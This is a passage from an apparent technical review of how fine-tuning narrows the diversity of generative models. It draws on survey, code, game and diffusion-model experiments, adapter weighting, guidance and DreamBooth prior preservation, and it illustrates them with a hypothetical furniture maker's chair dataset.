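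They also trained a model on 1,024 strings from a five-level grammar that took about 10,000 to learn. The model learned the lower-level rules but not the higher ones, so it produced new strings that were correct only in short stretches. An image model trained from scratch on too few chairs might similarly draw good joints in impossible places. Fine-tuning reduces this problem because the base model has already learned how chairs fit together, but it still has to learn whatever is peculiar to the workshop. *T-LoRA* found overfitting before the model had learned its subject, which suggests that with a single image there may be no good point to stop training.

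### Survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested how the number of examples affects diversity in language models, using three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey. They trained LoRA adapters on samples of different sizes from the same respondents, so the size of the dataset was the only thing they deliberately varied.

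Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a survey question with lettered answers. The researchers read the model's probability for each letter directly and calculated R, taking the target's collision probability from the share of pairs of real respondents in the same group who had agreed. As before, values above 1 mean mode collapse. These are the median ratios before fine-tuning:

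| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had collapsed on every survey, with ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio was close to 1, but small amounts of fine-tuning raised it to as much as 2.22 on the General Social Survey, leaving the model with less than half its original effective number of answers. Its ratio peaked at 1.39 on the World Values Survey and 1.34 on ANES. Beyond about 3,000 fine-tuning examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys.

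Each example is one person's answer to one question. The General Social Survey test used 376 questions, so 3,000 examples give about eight answers per question. The researchers evaluated 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group, of which 3,000 examples can cover at most a sixth. The models must therefore have generalised across questions or groups.

With the full datasets, the models also matched people's choices much better. The median total variation distance between model and human answers, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The improvement also held when the models were compared with respondents left out of the training data, with median ratios between 1.01 and 1.05.

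The figure of 3,000 partly reflects training length. Each model made three passes through its dataset, 16 examples at a time, so the smallest datasets gave only a few updates, compared with about 560 for 3,000 examples. This may be why the three collapsed models barely changed at the smallest sizes. Training on 300 answers for ten times as many passes would show how much of the improvement requires new answers.

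### Computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test with longer outputs, using Python solutions from CodeNet, a collection of submissions to programming contests. Instead of looking for exact matches, the researchers compared the programs' structure. They turned each program into a tree, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names, and counted the edits d needed to turn one tree into the other. The similarity is

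k = 1 − d/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of nodes in the trees. In one pair, each tree had 34 nodes and two edits separated them, so the similarity was 1 − 2/68 = 0.97.

They compared each model's programs with accepted human solutions to the same problems. These are the median ratios before and after fine-tuning on the full dataset, using only problems that the researchers could evaluate at both stages:

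| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Both Qwen models initially wrote programs that were more varied than people's, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the target by making their programs less varied. A comparison with only the original models would have shown this change as a loss of diversity. Gemma 2 2B was already so close to 1 before fine-tuning that its change means little.

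These ratios count only outputs that are valid Python. For Qwen3.5 4B, 13.5% of outputs were valid before fine-tuning and 89.7% afterwards, so its starting ratio is based on a small and perhaps unusual share of its outputs. The two Qwen models also had different default settings for reasoning before an answer, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the generated ones only had to be valid Python, so some of the variety in the models' programs may come from mistakes.

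### One correct move or several

In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) kept the dataset's size fixed and changed its variety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, in which a solver program can list all the best moves in a position. A plain dataset showed one best move per position, and an augmented dataset showed all of them.

Both datasets had the same positions and the same number of rows. For a position with three best moves, the plain dataset repeated the first of them in three rows, whereas the augmented dataset gave each move its own row. The experiment therefore also compares duplicated answers with varied ones.

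To measure diversity, the researchers sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game and computed their entropy. Models trained on the plain data became more accurate but much less varied. When they wrote out their reasoning before moving, they chose the same move in a given position almost every time, even though their training examples included reasoning that ended with the full set of best moves. Models that were trained on augmented data and wrote out their reasoning were about as accurate as the plain-data models on positions from training, and kept substantially more variety. Without written reasoning, the augmented models were often less accurate.

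A player that improves has to give up bad moves, so some loss of variety is unavoidable. Sha and colleagues calculated how much. If a position has n legal moves, k of them best, and the model chooses a best move with probability p, its entropy can be at most

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With three best moves, a perfect player can have up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of entropy. A player that always picks the same one of the three is just as accurate but has zero.

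The fine-tuned models fell below this ceiling, and most of them lost variety in the first few epochs, before they became accurate. Augmented training kept the models closer to the ceiling. The models trained without augmentation still reproduced their data faithfully, because it contained only one answer for each position. They had collapsed compared with the set of best moves, which the dataset did not represent.

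Raising the temperature, which makes less likely outputs more probable, did little to restore variety. Increasing it from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the base model but by only 0.09 for the model trained on plain data.

The study covers one main model and very small games, but its design isolates variety unusually well. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) also used fixed dataset sizes, and varied the diversity of both instructions and responses in language-model fine-tuning. More diverse data generally improved performance, and increasing the variety of responses at the finest of three levels helped most. The paper did not measure how varied the models' outputs were.

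### Varied images and copying

A more varied dataset can lead to more copying. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) trained models on equally large sets of 3D shapes from 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes. Memorisation rose moderately with the number of classes, while quality on test data stayed about the same from 32 classes upwards. With 100 classes instead of 16, each class has about a sixth as many examples, so each shape has fewer close neighbours.

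*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same pattern between classes of CIFAR-10. Models copied pictures of trucks and cars more often than pictures of aeroplanes and ships. The pictures of aeroplanes and ships resemble one another more, probably because of their blue backgrounds.

The reason may be that the exact optimum for a diffusion model is a weighted average of the training images. At a noise level of 0.2, the nearer of two photographs at distances 1 and 1.2 gets 99.6% of the weight. If both distances are four times smaller, at 0.25 and 0.3, the nearer photograph gets only 59%, so the model still blends the two. With even less noise, the model would settle on one of them in this case too.

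The blended image is new, but it may differ very little from either photograph. A low copying rate on a uniform dataset is therefore not evidence that the outputs are varied.

Exact duplicates have a different effect, because they give one image more weight without adding slight variations of it. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) duplicated part of a CIFAR-10 training set. The model memorised the duplicated images but still generated new images based on the rest. Thirty photographs from one afternoon fall between duplicates and a dense set of different images, so it is hard to predict how much the model will copy them.

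Captions can affect memorisation. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared image models trained on repeated images with either the same caption each time or different captions, and found that different captions slowed memorisation considerably. According to the survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), the same research found that memorisation was more likely when captions were more diverse across different images. A plausible reason is that the model can associate a caption with a particular image when no other image shares it.

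The evidence on variety is mixed. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* notes that earlier experiments on at most 2,000 CIFAR-10 images found that more diversity improved generalisation. It attributes the difference from its own results to the small scale and limited variety of those experiments. The number of classes is a crude measure of variety, since one class can be much more varied than another.

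### Thirty photographs or three thousand

Suppose the furniture maker can choose between three datasets: 30 photographs of different chairs in different rooms and from different angles; 30 photographs that look alike, all taken beside the workshop window; or 3,000 photographs like these from the same spot. None of these studies tested such a choice directly, so the predictions combine several kinds of evidence.

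With the 30 varied photographs, the model is more likely to learn that "velmo" refers to the oak and the joints, because the window and the angle are no longer constant. Its chairs should be more varied if training stops early. With long training, it may reproduce whole photographs, because each one has few similar photographs in the set. The maker would need to compare outputs with individual training pictures as well as with one another.

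Thirty photographs will still miss some of what the workshop makes. If rocking chairs are 2% of its output and the maker picks chairs at random, there is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of the 30 photographs shows one. The maker can avoid this by choosing the chairs deliberately, but the dataset would then no longer show how common each style is.

With the 30 similar photographs, the model will probably learn the window and the angle along with the chair. Stopping early can limit this but may also leave the chair inaccurate. Some outputs may be new in that they match no photograph, even though all the outputs show the same scene.

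With 3,000 similar photographs, copying should begin much later, after about 100 times as many steps if the proportional rule holds. The additional photographs can supply missing styles and their proportions, but not missing angles or rooms. The 3,000 photographs are therefore the best of the three datasets for a uniform catalogue, though the 30 varied photographs may well be more useful to a designer looking for ideas.

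### Why there is no single minimum size

The number of examples a model needs depends on what it has to learn. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which the number of images a model needed to go from copying its training data to generating new images grew in proportion to the data's intrinsic dimension. This is roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. A model needs fewer examples of a chair that changes only in colour than of one that also changes in shape, angle and lighting.

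Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) report in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* that people make style adapters from as few as 10 to 20 images. For each artist, they trained many adapters on different random selections of 15 works, and the adapters' weights clustered by artist. This suggests that 15 images are enough to identify a style, but they did not measure how varied the adapters' outputs were. A single image is often too few, because the model reproduces the image's content instead of its style (*Expanding the Content-Style Frontier*, 2025).

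*Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) trained adapters on the best 2, 5, 10, 12 or 15 images of a topic. Accuracy rose only slightly overall and hardly changed between 5 and 12 images. A developer who looked only at accuracy might stop at five, although five images could be too few to cover the topic's variety.

The dataset must be larger still to include rare styles. A random sample needs 59 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a style that makes up 5% of the source, 149 if the style makes up 2%, and 299 if it makes up 1%. A model usually needs more than one example to learn a style and how often it occurs.

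The figure of 3,000 survey answers does not carry over to photographs, because those answers were single letters from thousands of different people, and the models had to match how opinions were distributed. The furniture maker can instead train the model on increasing numbers of photographs and compare its outputs with held-out pictures from the intended range of rooms and angles. If the outputs stop getting closer to those pictures but still show the same window, the next photographs should come from somewhere else.

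## Experiments on adapter weight and guidance

After training an adapter, a user can still change how varied its images are without taking more photographs. The simplest way is to lower the adapter weight λ, which multiplies the adapter's update during generation. The user can also change how the sampler combines noise predictions, for example by including predictions from the base model. Most of the experiments below date from 2024 and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), so they are better evidence of how these controls work than of how strongly they affect current models.

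### Scaling down as a penalty

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed that lowering λ can have the same effect as adding a penalty during training. Let θ₀ be the base weights and Δ the adapter's full update, and suppose that fine-tuning reached a minimum of its loss at θ₀ + Δ. Close to a minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic:

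loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ₀ + Δ) + (θ − θ₀ − Δ)ᵀH(θ − θ₀ − Δ)

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The penalty grows with distance from the base weights, and it uses the same matrix, with a strength c:

c(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀)

At the minimum of the sum, the gradient is zero:

H(θ − θ₀ − Δ) + cH(θ − θ₀) = 0

If H is invertible, the solution is

θ = θ₀ + Δ/(1 + c)

This is the same adapter at weight λ = 1/(1 + c). A weight of 0.8 corresponds to c = 0.25, and a weight of 0.5 to c = 1, where the pulls towards the fine-tuned and base weights are equally strong. (Jena and colleagues write α for c, but here α is the constant that scales the adapter during training.)

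The result depends on the shape of the penalty. An ordinary penalty on squared distance, c‖θ − θ₀‖², would keep a fraction h/(h + c) of the update in a direction with curvature h. At c = 1, that is 90% where h = 9 but only 20% where h = 0.25, so the changes that most affect the loss would largely be kept. Lowering λ instead shrinks the update by the same factor in every direction. Many fine-tuning runs also stop before they reach a minimum, so for most adapters the equivalence is only approximate.

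Scaling takes far less compute than a training penalty, because a user can try ten values of λ on one finished adapter. Jena and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which required a new 32-GPU-hour run for each strength they tested. The strength that worked best for SDXL made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down.

They object to scaling for two reasons, however. First, it weakens the adapter equally at every step of generation, although early steps determine what kind of image emerges and later steps add detail. Second, the base model may lack the features the adapter has learned, so pulling the late steps towards it removes them. In the furniture maker's case, the base model would be useful early on, when the sampler determines the angle and the room, and the adapter would be useful later, for the oak grain, but a single low weight weakens the adapter throughout.

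### Averaging weights and mixing outputs

An adapter weight of 0.5 does not produce half its images from the base model and half from the fully adapted one. As a toy example, suppose a model outputs a single number from a Gaussian and its two parameters are the mean and standard deviation. These are 0 and 1 in the base model, and fine-tuning on narrow data moves them to 4 and 0.2.

| Way of combining the two models | Mean | Standard deviation |
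|---|---|---|
| Halfway parameters | 2 | 0.6 |
| Equal mixture of outputs | 2 | 2.13 |
| Average of noise predictions at every step | 3.0 | 0.45 |

The mixture's variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance between the two means, or (1 + 0.04)/2 + 4 = 4.52, so its standard deviation is 2.13. The halfway model and the mixture both have a mean of 2, but about 68% of the halfway model's outputs lie between 1.4 and 2.6, compared with less than 4% of the mixture's, because neither original model often produces such values.

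The last row comes from treating the Gaussians as diffusion models and using a deterministic sampler that averages their noise predictions. The result is a single narrow peak, closer to the fine-tuned model than to the base model. Several of the sampling methods below combine predictions this way.

The weights of an image network are not means and standard deviations, so applying half the update won't necessarily give half the style or restore half the lost variety. Scaling the update still creates one new model, whereas a mixture keeps the outputs of both old ones. To get a mixture, the furniture maker would switch the adapter off for half the images. The whole set would be varied, but half of it would be generic chairs, and the velmo chairs would be as alike as before.

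### Diversity and quality at different weights

Borse and colleagues measured diversity at three adapter weights. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 on 90 images in a painting style and 54 images of objects made of blue fire, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its variant Realistic Vision. They generated 30 images for each of 21 painting prompts and 30 blue-fire prompts. The table gives the mean LPIPS distance between images. The last column is for their method, FouRA, which applies the low-rank update to a frequency transform of the network's features and varies the effective rank during generation.

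| Style and base model | LoRA, 0.6 | LoRA, 0.8 | LoRA, 1 | FouRA, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.430 | 0.383 | 0.439 |
| Paintings, Realistic Vision | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.383 | 0.442 |
| Blue fire, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.503 |
| Blue fire, Realistic Vision | 0.498 | 0.485 | 0.468 | 0.504 |

Lowering the adapter weight from 1 to 0.6 raised diversity in all four cases, but the increase was large only for the paintings on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04, so the smaller differences could be noise. FouRA at full weight produced images at least as diverse as LoRA's at 0.6, which suggests that a different adapter design can preserve diversity without lowering the adapter's weight after training.

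A learned score that combines image quality, style and agreement with the prompt also rose as the LoRA weight fell. For the paintings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it rose from 22.3 at full weight to 27.2 at 0.6. Borse and colleagues suggest that images look more realistic at lower weights because the adapter has less effect, so part of the gain may come from a weaker style. They did not report diversity at a weight of 0, so the table does not show how much of the base model's diversity a weight of 0.6 recovered.

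A newer sweep found a much less regular response. In *DART*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took six public adapters for a video model that generates in 40 steps and attached them to a faster version that needs four. The adapters controlled features such as animation style, flight and camera movement. The researchers measured each adapter's effect on the fast model's videos as a fraction of its effect on the original model's. A value of 1 means the full effect, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means a change in the wrong direction.

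| Adapter weight | Video quality | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.893 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.901 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.903 | −0.46 |

Quality was lowest at the middle weight. The intended effect was strongest at 0.75, though still weak, and at full weight the adapters on average had the opposite effect. These are averages over only six adapters, whose individual values at full weight ranged from −1.27 to 0.34, so the small differences between weights may not recur with other adapters. The sweep did not measure diversity, but it shows that a weight that works on one version of a model may fail on another.

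Li and colleagues point out that a single weight scales all parts of an adapter together, so it can't correct the balance between them. Their method first aligns the adapter with the fast model and then gives each part its own weight. The method retained an average effect of 0.13, with quality nearly as high as without an adapter.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image models usually generate with classifier-free guidance, which gives up some variety for a closer match to the prompt. During training, developers remove the caption from a small share of the examples, typically 5% to 20%, so that the network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation, the sampler computes both predictions at every step and combines them:

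ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + w[ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

At a guidance scale w of 1, the guided prediction is the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect, and common settings are around 5 to 7.

Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, describe guidance as approximately sampling from a distribution proportional to

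p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w

Raising w therefore favours images that fit the prompt closely over images that fit it moderately well. Suppose the furniture maker's model draws side and front views equally often without a prompt, but draws 60% side views for "velmo chair". The odds of a side view are then 3 to 2. At w = 5 they become 3⁵ to 2⁵, or 243 to 32, so the model draws 88% of the chairs from the side. The effective number of views falls from 1.9 to 1.3, although the adapter and its weight have not changed.

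In *AutoLoRA*, Kasymov, Sendera and colleagues (2024) measured the combined effect of guidance and adapter weight. They used a public SDXL adapter for Disney princesses and generated 512 images of the character Anna at each setting. They calculated diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the image embeddings, and used a vision-language model to rate how recognisable Anna was, from 0 to 5.

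| Weight | Diversity, w = 1 | Anna score, w = 1 | Diversity, w = 5 | Anna score, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.346 | 0.04 | 0.218 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.337 | 0.15 | 0.208 | 4.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.341 | 0.50 | 0.221 | 4.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.357 | 0.69 | 0.243 | 4.54 |
| 1.3 | 0.401 | 0.46 | 0.283 | 3.98 |

Guidance reduced diversity by roughly 30% to 40% at every adapter weight, but without it the model hardly ever drew Anna. Most of the variety in the unguided images was therefore useless to someone who wanted that character.

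With or without guidance, diversity was lowest at a weight of around 0.6, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.6 reduced diversity. At 0.2, diversity recovered but Anna largely disappeared. Above 0.8, diversity rose while Anna became less recognisable, so errors may account for some of the increase. Errors don't explain the rise between 0.6 and 0.8, where the guided images became more varied and Anna became more recognisable.

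The sweep covers a single adapter and a single prompt, and its results contradict the pattern Borse and colleagues found at weights between 0.6 and 1. The two studies used different diversity scores, and "full weight" means a different amount of training for each adapter. Together, the studies do not support a general rule about whether lowering the weight raises or reduces diversity.

### Using the base model during sampling

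To meet their own objections to scaling, Jena and colleagues proposed annealed importance guidance, which changes the balance between the base and fine-tuned models as the image forms:

ε̂ = g(t) · ε_base + (1 − g(t)) · ε_tuned

The base model's share, g(t), starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the last step, so the base model determines the broad content and the fine-tuned model finishes the image. The Hugging Face example that lowers an adapter's weight from 1.5 to 0.2 during generation does the reverse, since the adapter is strongest at the start.

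Jena and colleagues compared annealed guidance with adapter scaling and KL penalties on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. For a given level of image preference, annealed guidance retained the most variety. Scaling came close on FID but covered fewer kinds of image, especially on SDXL. In a study with 36 participants, people preferred the annealed images for both diversity and quality, but the study compared them with images from the adapter at full strength, not a scaled one.

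These adapters were trained on a reward, a score that predicts human preferences, rather than to imitate a narrow dataset. Diversity was also measured against the base model, which is the wrong standard for "velmo chair".

Jones, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair*, compared scaling with another way of using the base model. They trained on one ordinary picture and a stylised version of it. One adapter learned the content and a second learned the style, and only the style adapter was active during generation. Their style guidance leaves the base model's usual guided prediction in place and adds a term for the style:

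λ_style[ε_style(styled prompt) − ε_base(plain prompt)]

At λ_style = 0, the result is the base model's picture. Jones and colleagues tested the method on portraits, animals and landscapes, measuring how close each image was to held-out examples of the style and how well it preserved the original picture. Style guidance balanced the two better than scaling the adapter weight did, both for their own adapters and for adapters from two other training methods. With their adapters, images for the same prompt also stayed varied as the style grew stronger, whereas adapters trained on the style image alone lost variety. That difference comes partly from the training, so it can't be attributed to the sampling method alone.

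The method in *AutoLoRA* combines the two models as

ε̂ = ε_base + γ(ε_LoRA − ε_base)

with separate classifier-free guidance for each. Kasymov and colleagues describe this as regaining variety from the base model, but their default γ is 1.5. A value between 0 and 1 would blend the models, while 1.5 goes past the adapted model and further away from the base. In the Gaussian example, this would reduce the standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.09.

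The results on images differed from those on Gaussians. With a pixel-art adapter on Stable Diffusion 3, diversity rose from 0.136 to 0.197, while agreement with the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.73 out of 5 and adherence to the style fell from 4.18 to 4.02. On SDXL, diversity rose only from 0.159 to 0.170. Kasymov and colleagues saw more detail in the images, which may account for some of the increase in diversity. The method doubles the generation time.

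Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often become poor at predicting noise without a prompt, which also lowers the quality of images generated with a prompt. They therefore took the no-prompt prediction from the base model and left the rest of guidance unchanged. With Versatile Diffusion, a model that produces variations of a given image, this improved FID from 8.38 to 6.68. Taking the no-prompt prediction from an unrelated model, PixArt-α, improved it further to 6.29.

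These tests measured quality, not the variety of outputs for one prompt. The swap might even reduce variety for the furniture maker. If the fine-tuned model already produces oak and window light without a prompt, ordinary guidance partly subtracts them. Replacing the fine-tuned model's unprompted prediction with the base model's leaves them in the difference that w multiplies.

A user can also draw on the base model's knowledge through the prompt. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Soboleva, Nakhodnov and Alanov (2025) combined predictions for two versions of a prompt, one with the trained word (such as "a velmo chair on a beach") and one without it ("a chair on a beach"). Mixed sampling uses both versions at every step. Switching uses the version without the trained word for the first few steps and the other version for the rest, and takes no extra computation.

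In tests on 30 subjects with 25 prompts each, mixed sampling raised automatic scores for agreement with the prompt and preserved the subject better than switching did. People judged it less favourably. In direct comparisons with ordinary sampling, they chose the mixed version 52% of the time for agreement with the prompt, 37% for likeness to the subject and 41% overall. They preferred ProFusion, a more elaborate method, to mixed sampling, but ProFusion needs four times as many network evaluations as ordinary sampling.

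Soboleva and colleagues also tried using the base model instead of the fine-tuned one to make the prediction for the ordinary word. This did not change the ranking of the methods, and the variant matched the original mixed sampling mainly at settings where the images had already lost much of the subject's likeness. Like Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, they did not measure how much the images differed from one another.

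### Moving away from the training images

*ProCreate, Don't Reproduce! Propulsive Energy Diffusion for Creative Generation* (Lu, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used the training images to steer the sampler. At each step, the ProCreate method estimates what the finished image will look like and finds the most similar training image. It then changes the noise prediction to make the two less similar. It also adds each batch of finished images to the set it compares against, so it steers later images away from earlier ones too.

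The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on ten images from each of eight categories, to generate one image for each of 40 held-out prompts, so the maximum Vendi score is 40. Recall is again the coverage of the real images, and precision is the share of outputs within the real images' range.

| Category | Sampling | Vendi | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modigliani paintings | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
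| | ProCreate | 22.2 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Burberry clothing | Ordinary | 26.2 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | ProCreate | 33.5 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pokémon | Ordinary | 21.5 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| | ProCreate | 22.5 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

For the Burberry designs, the outputs covered much more of the real range with little loss of precision, so the added variety mostly resembled real designs. The Modigliani images also became more varied, but more of them fell outside the range of the real paintings. FID improved from 35.1 to 14.1 for Burberry and from 16.7 to 9.3 for Modigliani. Each prompt had only one image, so these scores measure variety across prompts. The model could still have produced similar images when given the same prompt repeatedly.

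Lu and colleagues report that generating an image took 37 seconds instead of 3.1 at their usual setting. The push also needs tuning, since a weak one still allowed copies and a strong one damaged the image. The method reduces overall similarity without identifying which shared features matter, so with 30 photographs of oak chairs beside a window, it could remove the window, the oak or both.

### Blending several adapters

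A user can add several adapters to the same base model, each with its own weight:

W′ = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

Borse and colleagues blended their blue-fire and painting adapters this way. As both LoRA weights rose from 0.4 to 1, the combined score for quality, style and prompt agreement fell from 33.4 to 30.3. Some images lost one of the styles, and others had errors such as a fox with several tails or a bird without a head. With FouRA adapters, the score fell only from 33.5 to 33.1. Borse and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to less overlap between the two updates, which they measured by projecting one adapter's weights onto the directions the other uses.

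Jones and colleagues instead blended styles in the noise predictions. They added one style-guidance term per adapter, each with its own strength, and their example pictures show smooth transitions between two styles. This method requires a separate noise prediction for each adapter at every step.

Neither experiment measured the variety of the blended images, and a blend is not necessarily more varied than its parts. Suppose the furniture maker trains one adapter on photographs from the workshop and another on photographs from a showroom. Blending them may put every chair in the same hybrid room. Choosing one adapter at random for each image gives two kinds of room, so the effective number of rooms is 2. Random choice is therefore better for a varied catalogue, while blending is useful when every image should combine both styles.

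### What a user can recover without retraining

Setting λ to 0 restores the base model exactly but removes the velmo style. Sampling can keep the style and regain variety only to the extent that the base model, or another available model, has already learned what is missing. The base model was trained on images of chairs from many angles and in many rooms, so a lower weight or base-model predictions in the early steps could bring these back. But nobody photographed the workshop's rocking chair. The base model can draw a generic one and the adapter can make it oak, but no sampling method can supply the workshop's actual design or how often the workshop makes it.

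Features that the adapter learned together are also hard to separate afterwards. When Jones and colleagues applied style guidance to an adapter trained on a single style image, the outputs kept more of the original picture but still tended to reproduce content from the training image. Their own adapter did better because a second adapter had absorbed that image's content during training. If the velmo adapter has learned the window and the oak together, new captions or photographs from other rooms are more likely to help than a lower weight.

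Full fine-tuning allows the same scaling if the user has kept the base weights, since W₀ + λ(W − W₀) plays the same role as a scaled adapter. Without the base weights, the user can use noise predictions from another model, as Phunyaphibarn and colleagues did, but cannot undo the fine-tuning.

Diversity can rise or fall as the adapter weight changes, so the furniture maker would have to test several weights, using the same prompts and starting noise for each. The maker should keep guidance fixed in the first comparison and vary it in a second. Comparing the generated images with held-out photographs matters more here than getting the highest diversity score.

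## Experiments on forgetting and regularisation

Setting an adapter's weight to 0 reverses all the damage from fine-tuning, but it also removes the new style. Regularisation is meant to limit the damage during training, so that one model can draw both a velmo chair and a convincing orchid. Most methods do this by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model in some respect. Few of the experiments measured whether these methods also keep the velmo chairs varied.

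### Two effects of the same updates

Forgetting and narrowing both happen because every prompt uses the same weights, which fine-tuning changes. For the prompt "velmo chair", moving probability towards the 30 photographs lowers the loss, so narrowing follows directly from training. The loss has no term for orchids, so any forgetting of how to generate them is a side effect.

Forgetting and loss of diversity can each occur without the other. The thesis *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on dogs, toys, cats, backpacks and plushies, one after another. After the cat stage, a model trained without any safeguard had forgotten the dogs and drew cats when the prompt asked for a dog, but the cats still varied in type, pose and style.

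By contrast, a model trained on all five concepts together in the thesis forgot almost nothing, but its backpack pictures had the same diversity score (1.14) as those of the model without a safeguard. The training photographs of backpacks may also have looked alike, in which case the low variety was not a fault.

### Language drift and prior preservation

*DreamBooth* introduced the standard remedy for image models. For example, it pairs each photograph of a particular dog with the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that identifies the subject. The word "dog" lets the model use what it learned about dogs in pre-training. In a test on five subjects, the similarity between generated images and the real subject was 0.744 with the correct class word, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When backpacks were captioned as cans, the model sometimes generated cylindrical backpacks.

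As training continues, the class word without the identifier, as in "a dog", starts to produce the trained dog. *DreamBooth* calls this language drift, a term from research on language models that lose general knowledge of a language during fine-tuning. It also describes a second problem, reduced diversity, in which the subject tends to appear only in the poses and views of the training photographs, especially after long training.

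To counter both, the method generates images of the class with the base model before training starts, then trains on them alongside the real photographs. The loss is the average over images, noise and noise levels of

w‖x̂(z, c) − x‖² + λw′‖x̂(z_pr, c_pr) − x_pr‖²

In the first term, x is a photograph of the subject, z is the same photograph with noise added, and c is the caption "a [V] dog". The network's estimate of the clean photograph is x̂(z, c), and w is a weight that depends on the noise level. Estimating the clean image is equivalent to predicting the noise, apart from the weighting. The second term has the same form but uses x_pr, an image the base model generated from the prompt c_pr, "a dog". The factor λ sets the strength of this second term, the prior-preservation loss. The usual recipe uses λ = 1, about 1,000 generated images and about 1,000 training steps.

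*DreamBooth* tested the added term by fine-tuning Imagen, Google's image model, on 15 subjects:

| Measure | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of random class members to the subject | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Similarity of the subject's generated pictures to its photographs | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Diversity of the subject's pictures for one prompt (LPIPS) | 0.371 | 0.391 |
| Agreement with the prompt | 0.306 | 0.308 |

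Without the term, pictures of random dogs looked almost as much like the trained dog as pictures meant to show it. Adding the term largely separated the two groups of pictures. It had a much smaller effect on the diversity of the subject's own pictures, which rose by about 5%.

The difference arises because the two terms of the loss use different prompts. A flexible enough network could minimise both at once by copying the photographs for "a [V] dog" and drawing ordinary dogs for "a dog". The mixture formula does not apply because it assumes a single prompt. The generated images can make the trained subject more varied only through the shared weights.

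The term also appears to reduce likeness somewhat, with similarity falling from 0.712 to 0.684. Average similarity is biased against varied outputs, which may explain part of that fall.

### Damage to unrelated concepts

*DreamBooth* also reported that, with careful settings, large image models seemed to learn a new subject without forgetting or overfitting. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, tested this on concepts unrelated to the training photographs. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on each of ten subjects, including a lamp, a cat and a lighthouse, using about five photographs per subject. They used prior preservation throughout, with 200 generated images.

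They then gave the base and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 prompts from real users, with the same starting noise. The two models' pictures differed at least slightly for almost every prompt, and some of the fine-tuned model's pictures no longer matched the prompt at all. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model drew lamps, the pictures would have been nearly identical for almost all of these prompts.

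Laria and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge by using the models as classifiers. They added noise to a real photograph, had the model predict the noise once with each possible label as the prompt, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, across the ten subjects. Drift correction is the remedy they propose.

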